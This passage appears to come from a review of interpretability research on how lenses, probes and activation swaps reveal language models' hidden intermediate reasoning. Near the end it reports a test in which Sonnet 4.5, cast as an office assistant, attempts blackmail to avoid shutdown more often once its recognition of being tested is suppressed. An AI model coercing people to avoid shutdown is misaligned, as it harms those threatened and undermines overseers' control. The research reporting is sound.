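| Ordering: arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

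Some of these differences amount to only a few questions. On multi-hop questions, for example, the counts for the two lenses differ by two (17 against 19). Where the answer was readable, the J-lens showed it one or two layers earlier than the logit lens at the median.

In the ordering puzzles, a wrong answer ranked first more often than the right one, but this doesn't mean that the model leaned towards a wrong answer. When a question had several wrong options, the researchers counted whichever one the lens ranked highest. If the lens ranked five objects at random, a wrong one would come first four times as often as the right one.

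Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this part of their study, so the readouts show that the answer was present before the reasoning, but not that the model used it to write the steps or to give the final answer. As the "Texas" example showed, a model can leave a readable word unused.

### An answer or a good guess?

The control rules out a lens that favours any word of the right kind, but not one that favours a single common word. Suppose a model is biased towards "True" on every deduction question before it does any reasoning, and usually gives "True" as its final answer. Most of its correct answers will then be "True", so among the questions that the study keeps, the lens will often show the right answer early and seldom the wrong one, even though the early bias had nothing to do with the clues. Likewise, if most of the celebrities were born in the United States, "dollar" would be a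 good guess at the currency even without identifying the celebrity. A stricter control would change only the celebrity, or one clue, and check whether the readout changes to match.

Including questions that a model gets wrong also helps, because the model's answer then differs from the correct one. Han and colleagues tested a final-answer probe on Qwen3-8B with multiple-choice questions. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's choice 79.8% of the time and the correct option 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking what the model would answer. It also worked at positions before the trace had mentioned any option by letter, where its accuracy was 40 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common letter. However, the model had already written some of its reasoning by then.

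Their puzzles with several named candidates gave the opposite result. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them when it wrote out its reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.0%. The probe's accuracy was still 18.1% halfway through the reasoning, but reached 85.7% one token before the conclusion first named the answer. A small probe on a single vector could have missed the answer, but the result fits the ordering puzzles, where the lenses also failed to find the answer in advance.

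### Simple sums first, longer ones in writing

An older study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), found a similar split within single problems. The researchers gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and had them write out the steps. Finding B takes one operation and finding A takes two. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000.

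Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, the best probe for B, the one-step value, was 99.7% accurate, and the best probe for A was 54.7% accurate. The accuracy for A reached 100% during the written steps. When the equations came in the opposite order, the one-step value was still the one readable early. A value that needed three operations was readable only 25.1% of the time before the written steps. Eight other models showed much the same pattern on the two-step problem.

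The linear probe is less likely to be doing the calculation itself here than in the carry experiments, because the problems mix addition and subtraction. The second digit raises the result in some problems and lowers it in others, and a linear probe can't account for that change from the separate digits and operator alone. The probe's success on B is therefore fairly good evidence that the model had done the calculation.

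The 54.7% for A is harder to interpret. It is well above the 10% expected from picking a digit at random, so the model may sometimes have finished both steps early. But every value in these problems is a single digit, which limits what A can be. If the problem contains "A = 8 + B", for example, A can only be 8 or 9, so a probe could be right half the time without any information about B.

A readable value can also be irrelevant to the answer. Some problems included an equation for a variable C that didn't affect the answer. The probe recovered C 99.1% of the time before the written steps, but its best accuracy during them was 34.5%. The model had apparently calculated C as it read the problem, although the worked examples in the prompt showed that such values weren't needed.

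Kudo and colleagues also tested the early values by patching. They changed the last digit in B's equation, ran the model on the altered problem, and copied the vectors for that digit and the next token, from layer 12 upwards, into the original run. The model gave the altered problem's answer in all 2,000 tests. Patching the later tokens of the question never changed the answer. But when they made the model follow the original written steps after the patch, it always gave the original answer.

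The early state therefore affected the answer through the text the model then wrote. It is less clear that the solved value had this effect, because the patch covered the changed digit and the written steps begin by restating the equations. The model could have copied the new digit into those steps and done the calculation there, without using the value of B that the probe had found.

### What happens when the steps are missing?

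The most direct way to test whether a model needs its written steps is to remove them. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five small chat models on four kinds of two-choice question. They also trained probes on the last token before the reasoning to predict the final answer, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

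On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the AUC for predicting the final answer before any reasoning was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. It was lower on logical deduction, ranging from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on that task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism questions. So a model can follow reasoning steps that it doesn't need in order to answer, as in the patching experiment by Kudo and colleagues.

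They also pushed the models' vectors along the probe's direction, which flipped more answers than pushes of the same size along unrelated directions. In one case, the model supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they pushed at every token the model wrote, so the result doesn't show that the state *before* the reasoning determined the answer. The push rarely changed the answer in the one reasoning model they tried.

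There is some evidence that reasoning models also decide early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. But deciding whether to call a tool is simpler than answering a mathematics problem, and the wording of the request may often determine the decision.

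Boppana and colleagues cut off DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at various points in their reasoning on exam questions and made them choose an option immediately. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, these forced answers often matched the eventual answer from the start of the trace. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, they began near chance and improved as the trace went on. Stopping each trace once a probe could predict the final answer with enough confidence reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

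*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp change partway through many traces, often within a single step, after which the probability of the final answer stays the same. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance. This finding concerns the steps after the change, and those before it may still have been essential.

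### Partial traces in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, combined cut-off traces with the logit lens. They tested three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 school-level word problems and a set of AIME competition problems, each in 11 languages. They showed each model a growing share of its own trace and asked for the answer each time. With none of the trace, accuracy on the word problems was already around 20% in English, French and Chinese.

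To exclude cases where the model could copy the answer from its own text, they calculated a latent reasoning score:

score = average over r of a(r) × (1 − g(r))

Here r is the share of the trace given to the model, and a(r) is the model's accuracy at that point. The term g(r) is the share of correct cases in which the given text already contains the answer. If the model solves 60% of the problems from half a trace, and a third of those half-traces already contain the answer, that point contributes 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

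| Model and language | Word problems | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, English | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 32B, English | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 7B, Swahili | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 32B, Swahili | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The score excludes copied answers but not steps the model has already written out. If the problem is (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and the visible trace ends with "so we have 42", the model only has to add 7, and the answer, 49, isn't in the text yet. A correct answer here counts fully as latent reasoning, although the model wrote out most of the calculation. The results from empty traces are better evidence that a model can answer without writing out the steps. Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed.

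The model might also remember the answer from its training data. To check, the researchers took word problems that the model had solved without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems in at least one of ten attempts. When it could write a new trace, this share fell to 20%. The old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems, so these figures somewhat overstate memorisation. The test counted only how often the old answer came back. The remaining 68% can't all count as reasoning, because a model that gives a different wrong answer has neither remembered nor recalculated. The model also solved 81% of the English problems after they were reworded, which suggests that it wasn't just matching the exact text.

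Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track how the correct answer's rank changes from layer to layer. For any one model, the curves looked much alike in all 11 languages, even where accuracy differed a lot. In the larger models, the answer began to stand out in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that the languages share an internal process. But they tracked only the answer's first token, which in Qwen models is a single digit, so 18 and 104 were both tracked as "1". The curves could look similar just because the model is about to write a digit in every language.

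They also tested Nemotron-32B, which they describe as trained with reinforcement learning. It often wrote the correct answer within about the first fifth of its steps and then kept reasoning. Its latent reasoning score on the English word problems was only 0.11, because the answer was usually already in the trace. Many of its later steps may have been unnecessary, but a reader could see that from the trace without a lens.

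### Scoring the final answer after every step

If an answer becomes readable partway through a trace, the change may mark an important step. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses this idea to improve reinforcement learning. In its training method, a model writes four solutions to a problem, then writes two alternative continuations from one point in each. If the alternatives are better or worse than the original, the step after that point deserves some of the credit or blame. Starting a continuation after the outcome is settled is wasteful, so the method needs to find the steps that matter.

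One version of the method, called LENS-SHIFT, uses the logit lens to choose the point. It waits until the solution is finished and takes the answer that the model ended up with. It then goes back to up to 16 line breaks in the text. At each one, it adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is", feeds in the answer's tokens a_1, a_2 and so on, and records their log probabilities at each layer:

b_l = log p_l(a_1) + log p_l(a_2) + …

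This gives one number per layer, which together form a profile of how strongly each layer favours the answer. The score for the text between two line breaks is the distance between the profiles before and after it:

score = √((b_1′ − b_1)² + (b_2′ − b_2)² + …)

The system splits the solution just before the text with the highest score. Suppose a three-layer model gives a one-token answer probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10% before a step, and 1%, 10% and 80% after it. The changes in the natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0, 1.61 and 2.08, so the score is 2.63.

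Because the score uses logarithms, small changes in tiny probabilities can have a large effect. A rise from 0.001% to 0.02% at one early layer would score 3.00 by itself, more than the whole change in the example. The logit lens is least reliable at early layers, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model's likely answer has changed.

The table compares LENS-SHIFT with the better of two simpler rules, which split a solution at its midpoint or where the model's wording was most surprising. The last column shows PROBE-JS, which also prompts the model for the answer at each line break but measures only how its output distribution changes. The numbers are average accuracies on three sets each of mathematics and programming problems.

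| | Better simple rule | LENS-SHIFT | PROBE-JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 20.7% | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Nemotron-9B, mathematics | 40.9% | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, programming | 31.0% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| Nemotron-9B, programming | 64.5% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 31.8% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

LENS-SHIFT improved on the simple rules by 0.9 to 4.2 points in mathematics, but did worse than the better simple rule in two of the three programming tests. PROBE-JS matched or beat LENS-SHIFT in five of the six rows. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking the model for its answer after each step, and reading the middle layers seems to add little.

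The paper also distinguishes the chance of a correct answer if the model has to answer now from the chance if it can keep reasoning. In one AIME problem, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think reached a point after which all 16 sampled continuations were correct. Those continuations could still include more reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the model could have stopped there and answered correctly.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

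Some experimental models write no steps at all. CODI trains a model on written solutions to do its intermediate reasoning in a short series of hidden vectors, feeding each one back in as the next input. In a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens shows the two intermediate values of three-step word problems in the third and fifth of the six vectors. Replacing those vectors with averages from problems that have the same intermediate values leaves accuracy unchanged, while averages from problems with different values reduce it. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports that CODI's even-numbered steps store numbers and its odd-numbered steps calculate, which would fit this result if the count starts from zero. The final answer does not appear in the Llama model's six vectors, because the written solutions it learned from leave out the last step. The intermediate values are also readable in many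 problems that the model gets wrong, so a correct value in the right place doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

This pattern does not hold in longer calculations. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models to multiply a running value by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 7 and 4, the value goes from 3 to 22 and then to 39. The logit lens showed the intermediate values in calculations with two or three steps, but with four or more it reliably showed only the last one or two. When the divisor was a prime number such as 41, accuracy fell sharply and the late intermediate values were no longer readable either. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the model has to remember about earlier inputs. With a divisor of 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so many differences between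 earlier inputs stop mattering. Multiplying by a nonzero input with a prime divisor always keeps different values distinct, so every earlier input continues to matter. In the two-step problems, the intermediate value was readable in all six vectors, but patching could correct a run with a wrong second input only at the start of the series. Restoring the later vectors had no effect, even though the value was still readable there.

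## Does the model use what a lens reads?

A model may use the word that a lens reads, leave it unused, or rely on information that the lens doesn't show. A chart of the lens's readings looks the same in the first two cases, so researchers tell them apart by changing the hidden vectors and checking whether the output changes. In Claude models, swapping one readable word for another redirects the answer to most two-step questions. In a small Gemma model, however, "Texas" is readable at two positions in one prompt, but researchers can redirect the answer by changing it at only one of them.

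### How a swap works

Patching, described in the first section, replaces a whole hidden vector with one from another run, so it tests everything in the vector at once. If a vector from a question about Japan changes the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the model may have used the country encoded in the vector, or it may have used a capital it had already retrieved.

A swap is narrower, because it changes only the part of the vector that a lens associates with two chosen words. The J-lens gives each word a direction at each layer, which is the word's row of the matrix W_U J_l. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues exchange a source word s for a target word t in three steps:

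1. Put the two directions side by side in a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Work out how much of each direction the vector contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (it gives the least-squares fit).
3. Exchange the two amounts, which turns c into σ(c), and leave the rest of the vector h alone. This gives the edited vector h′:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden vector is (3.3, 0.4, 2). This vector contains 3 parts "spider", 0.5 parts "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 2), so c = (3, 0.5). After the exchange, it contains 0.5 parts "spider", 3 parts "ant" and the same remainder, which add up to (2.3, 2.4, 2).

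The pseudoinverse is needed because the two directions overlap. Using the dot product of the original vector with the "ant" direction (2.3) would greatly overstate how much "ant" the vector contains.

### From eight legs to six

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token position, the model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6".

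A swap can also change a word that comes before the one it targets. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning", so the model seems to have used the planned rhyme to choose that word.

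The researchers then tested 50 two-hop questions, which require one fact to find another. They picked each replacement at random from the same category, such as another animal, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit lens and the tuned lens changed the answer substantially less often in all three models.

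When these swaps succeeded in Sonnet 4.5, the model apparently still had to turn the new concept into an answer. The swaps could also have worked without that step if the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", because swapping the animals would then also swap a little of the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If the animal swap worked only because of this overlap, it should take effect at the same depth as a direct swap of the answer. In the successful trials, the only ones compared, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% at the median.

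Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers a related objection in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A model might represent "Paris" as a general Frenchness plus a direction for capital cities. It could name the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding the two, without first identifying France. Replacing "France" with "China" would still change the answer, because it would replace the Frenchness.

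On this account, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same layers. Anthropic's follow-up experiments on Claude showed otherwise, which persuaded Nanda. But when Nanda's team tried to replicate the result on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy to require two separate steps. So there is good evidence that Claude looks up one fact and then uses it to find another, but not yet that Qwen does.

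### How much of the effect is in the readable part?

Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. For "China", for example, they would average the hidden vectors over prompts that imply China through different clues, then subtract the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into a part that 25 J-lens directions could rebuild and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted across 90 two-hop prompts.

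| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The readable part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held at its original values | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from a small part of the vector. The researchers conclude from the last row that the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept in readable form. That is plausible, but holding the readable part fixed also keeps supplying the original concept to every later layer, which could by itself move the answer back toward the original.

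### Where swaps fail

If a model stores "France" in a form that many of its parts can use, replacing it with "China" should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on sixteen kinds of question, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps for each kind. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the correct new answer the model's top answer. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101.

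Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. At normal strength, none of the 48 number-word swaps worked (discussed in the section on arithmetic), while 76 of the 144 swaps in the other three categories did (53%).

Swaps tended to fail when the hidden vector had only a small component along the source word's direction. The formula partly explains this. If a vector contains 0.1 parts of the source word and none of the target, exchanging the amounts moves it 1/25 as far as in the spider example. A failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the edit may have been too small or the model may store the concept along a different direction.

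An edit's success also depends on the choice of direction, and the best direction depends on the edit's purpose. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B five examples of countries and capitals, then asked for one more. Swapping the country at its own token worked for 73% of pairs with J-lens directions but only 2% with logit-lens directions at the same layer. Copying the whole vector from a prompt about the other country worked for up to 99%. When they pushed the last token's vector towards a new capital, logit-lens directions worked for at least 90% of items from layer 7 of 34, while J-lens directions reached that rate only from layer 28.

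They attribute the difference to what each direction represents. The logit-lens direction for "Tokyo" is the one the output stage reads, so when it is added at the last token, it reaches the output almost unchanged. Later layers usually turn the J-lens direction into the word, so it is better suited to changing the information the model works from. In the middle of the network, the two directions for a word are nearly unrelated.

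This helps to reconcile two opposing assessments of the J-lens, neither of which holds for every kind of edit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls J-lens directions useful for interventions and treats the other lenses as mainly decoding tools. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* concludes from its work on Minerva-7B that the J-lens is more useful for reading than for editing. That paper's intervention used only 25 prompts, 18 of them from one category, and removing a false statement's direction made the response worse in three cases.

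### "Texas" in two places

Zahedi and colleagues' most informative test uses the Dallas question from the first section. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens shows "Texas" at both "Dallas" and the last token, "is". If the model first works out the state to find the capital, it could get the state from either position.

They edited one layer at one token at a time, with a slightly different swap:

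h′ = h − (h·d_o)d_o + s|h·d_o|d_n

Here d_o and d_n are the directions for the old and new words, scaled to length 1. The formula removes the old word and adds s times as much of the new one, with s = 4 for these prompts. The table shows the results for the American cities that the model got right without an edit.

| | At the city's token | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| State in the J-lens's top five (median) | From layer 7 | From layer 23 |
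| Swapping the state gives the new capital | 92% | At most 8% |
| Copying the whole vector changes the answer | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |

Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the "Dallas" token changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which random changes of the same size never did. The same replacement at the last token made the model answer "California". The model therefore seems to find the capital using the state at the city's token, even though "Texas" appears just before "Austin" in the last token's column, as if one led to the other.

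The last row shows that the last token matters, since its vector as a whole determines the answer from layer 25 onwards. But the part of that vector that reads as "Texas" does not lead to "Austin". The edit may have been too strong, because adding four times as much "California" so close to the output could have drowned out a "Sacramento" that the model was also producing. Repeating the swap at lower strengths would help to rule this out.

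For cities outside the United States, the model could use the country to find the capital. Swapping the country at the city's token gave the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. The readouts were misleading in a different way here, because they suggested a memorised link from city to capital that skips the country. At the last token, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country, or earlier, in 77% of cases.

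A better lens of the same kind still couldn't show whether the model uses what the lens reads. Each lens applies fixed matrices to a single vector, so two identical vectors at the same layer get the same readout, even if later layers use one and not the other. The J-lens includes only the average effect of later layers, so it can't show what they do with "Texas" at one position.

Gurnee and colleagues' swaps locate the effect less precisely because they changed every token position at once. The change from "8" to "6" shows that Claude used "spider" somewhere, but not that every cell showing "spider" contributed.

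### "Spanish" without any effect

The same difference between stored and used information appears when Claude performs several tasks on one text. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage, asked different questions about the passage, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at each question's tokens.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
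| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task. Swapping the name affected the answer almost every time when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but barely affected the other tasks. Claude must still have had information about the language to continue in Spanish, so it presumably got that information from somewhere the swap did not affect.

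### Used but not readable

In another of the team's tests, the lens didn't show the relevant information. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks at roughly the right width, which requires tracking how many characters are in each line. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readout while it did this, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

When the researchers asked how long a line was, the J-lens did show numbers, and the swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the number's name, the J-lens showed numbers even more often, although the model never had to write the number, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model can therefore use the same information without the lens showing it, then convert it into a form the lens can read when a question requires it.

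The readable content, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, also accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. This leaves most of each vector undescribed, although the swaps of averaged vectors showed that a small share of the variance doesn't mean a small effect. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports that content outside the J-space affects Llama-70B even when the model outputs a denial that anyone has inserted it.

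For some words, the gap comes from the way the J-lens averages over contexts. In Zahedi and colleagues' antonym test, described earlier, and a similar translation test, swaps worked for at most 7% of pairs, although copying the whole vector usually worked. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse in the readout at their own token. "Flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, while "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over many texts keeps a word's consistent effects and loses those that depend on its sense. Names have fewer meanings, so averaging loses less of their effect. A lens tested on questions about countries could therefore look more reliable than it would be on ordinary prose.

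### Suppressing the readable words

Besides swapping individual concepts, Gurnee and colleagues tested whole tasks with the deletion described earlier, which removes the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token but leaves the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions almost to zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions and sentiment judgements.

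On GSM8K, the deletion hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. The team attributes this difference to the written steps, which record intermediate values so that the model no longer has to hold them in the J-space.

This fits the evidence from earlier sections, but the experiment's design also favours written solutions. When the model is about to write an intermediate value such as "21", that token is probably among its ten most likely outputs, so it isn't deleted. In a direct answer, 21 is never the next token, so the deletion can remove it. The deletion may affect written solutions less partly because it removes fewer of their intermediate values. Deleting those values in both versions would be a fairer test of the explanation, as long as the model could still write the numbers.

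### A correct count and a wrong answer

Information can also be present in the middle layers without reaching the output. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1.

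Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model answered incorrectly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often work out the right count, then suppress it near the output.

The probes don't fully support the first part of this conclusion. Each letter had its own probe. If a vector contains the word's spelling, with an amount for each letter, the probe for "i" could extract the count from it. The model may therefore represent the spelling of "distribution" without having counted the letter that the prompt asks about.

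For the second part, they used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last feedforward step, 9 at the last attention step and 8 at the last feedforward step. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feedforward step.

The gap can grow without anything suppressing the correct answer. Suppose a middle layer gives the wrong count a probability of 2% and the correct count 1%, and the last layer gives them 60% and 30%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 30, but the correct count's probability also rises thirtyfold, and the odds between the two stay the same. The researchers also measured the gap only on wrong answers, where the wrong count has to end up with the higher probability.

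Their patching experiment avoids this problem by using scores instead of probabilities. They define Δ as the correct count's score minus the average score of the two strongest wrong tokens. They take a prompt, change its word or letter so that the answer should differ, and then put back one piece of the original run. The share of the original preference that this restores is

restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

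If Δ is 2 in the original run and −1 in the altered one, a patch that brings it to 0.5 restores half of the preference. Restoring the original output of one attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention step) in Qwen's last layer gave about −10% to −15%, which means the patch made the model favour the correct count less.

This is better evidence of suppression than the growing gap, but the researchers patched only prompts on which the original run already favoured the correct count. The result therefore shows that the head can work against a correct answer, but not that it caused Qwen's wrong answers. A direct test would be to remove the head's contribution on prompts that Qwen gets wrong and check whether its answers improve.

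### Is the J-lens bound to find influential directions?

The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on what a model writes, so it may seem unsurprising that editing them changes the output. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They note that J-lens directions could all affect the output because of how the method finds them, yet have little else in common. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects more harshly that the whole analysis rests on reportability, meaning what a model is ready to put into words.

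Gurnee and colleagues accept part of this. They write that some link between the J-lens and the model's verbal reports is expected from the definition, but that the lens's ability to show unspoken reasoning steps is less obvious. The spider example supports them. By definition, adding the "ant" direction should make the model more likely to write "ant", but that gives no reason to expect it to write "6".

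Butlin and colleagues also think the main result is significant and could not have been predicted. They agree that some of Claude's internal content is available for both report and reasoning, but are not convinced that it forms a unified system. They expect the J-space to match any such system only roughly, because the J-space depends on which words are single tokens.

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), are more favourable to the swap experiments. These two neuroscientists helped develop the theory of consciousness that Anthropic's team drew on. In their first draft, they asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way and compete for limited room. Anthropic then added the test with mixtures of two countries, described earlier, and another in which Claude's performance fell moderately when it had to hold a concept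 in mind while doing arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache take these results as signs of limited capacity, though they don't know whether the limits resemble human ones.

Nanda expects errors in a J-lens direction to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and making the edit stronger to compensate also increases the error.

Nanda is also cautious about edits made while a model writes a long response. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The team concluded that recognising the test had helped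 keep the model from blackmail. Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing such words, and that their absence from the text may then have affected what it did next. The patch in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems also took effect through the written steps. Keeping the written reasoning the same with and without the edit would help separate the edit's direct effect on behaviour from its effect through the text.

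The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B also had mixed results, reproducing the effects of swaps on multilingual prompts but not on poetry or arithmetic. Nanda says the failures could be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model. For now, the best causal evidence that a lens can follow a calculation step by step comes from Claude models, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect.

Even a successful swap does not show how the model connects the concepts it uses. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether J-lens interventions could change which role a model assigns to which item, as in who did what to whom. The interventions did not change the assignments, although edits along the same directions did shift what two of the three models wrote about the roles. Positive controls detected a causal effect where one existed, so a weak method is a less likely explanation for the negative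 result. A lens may therefore correctly identify the people in a problem, and an edit may change what the model writes about their roles, without either reaching the information the model uses to assign those roles.
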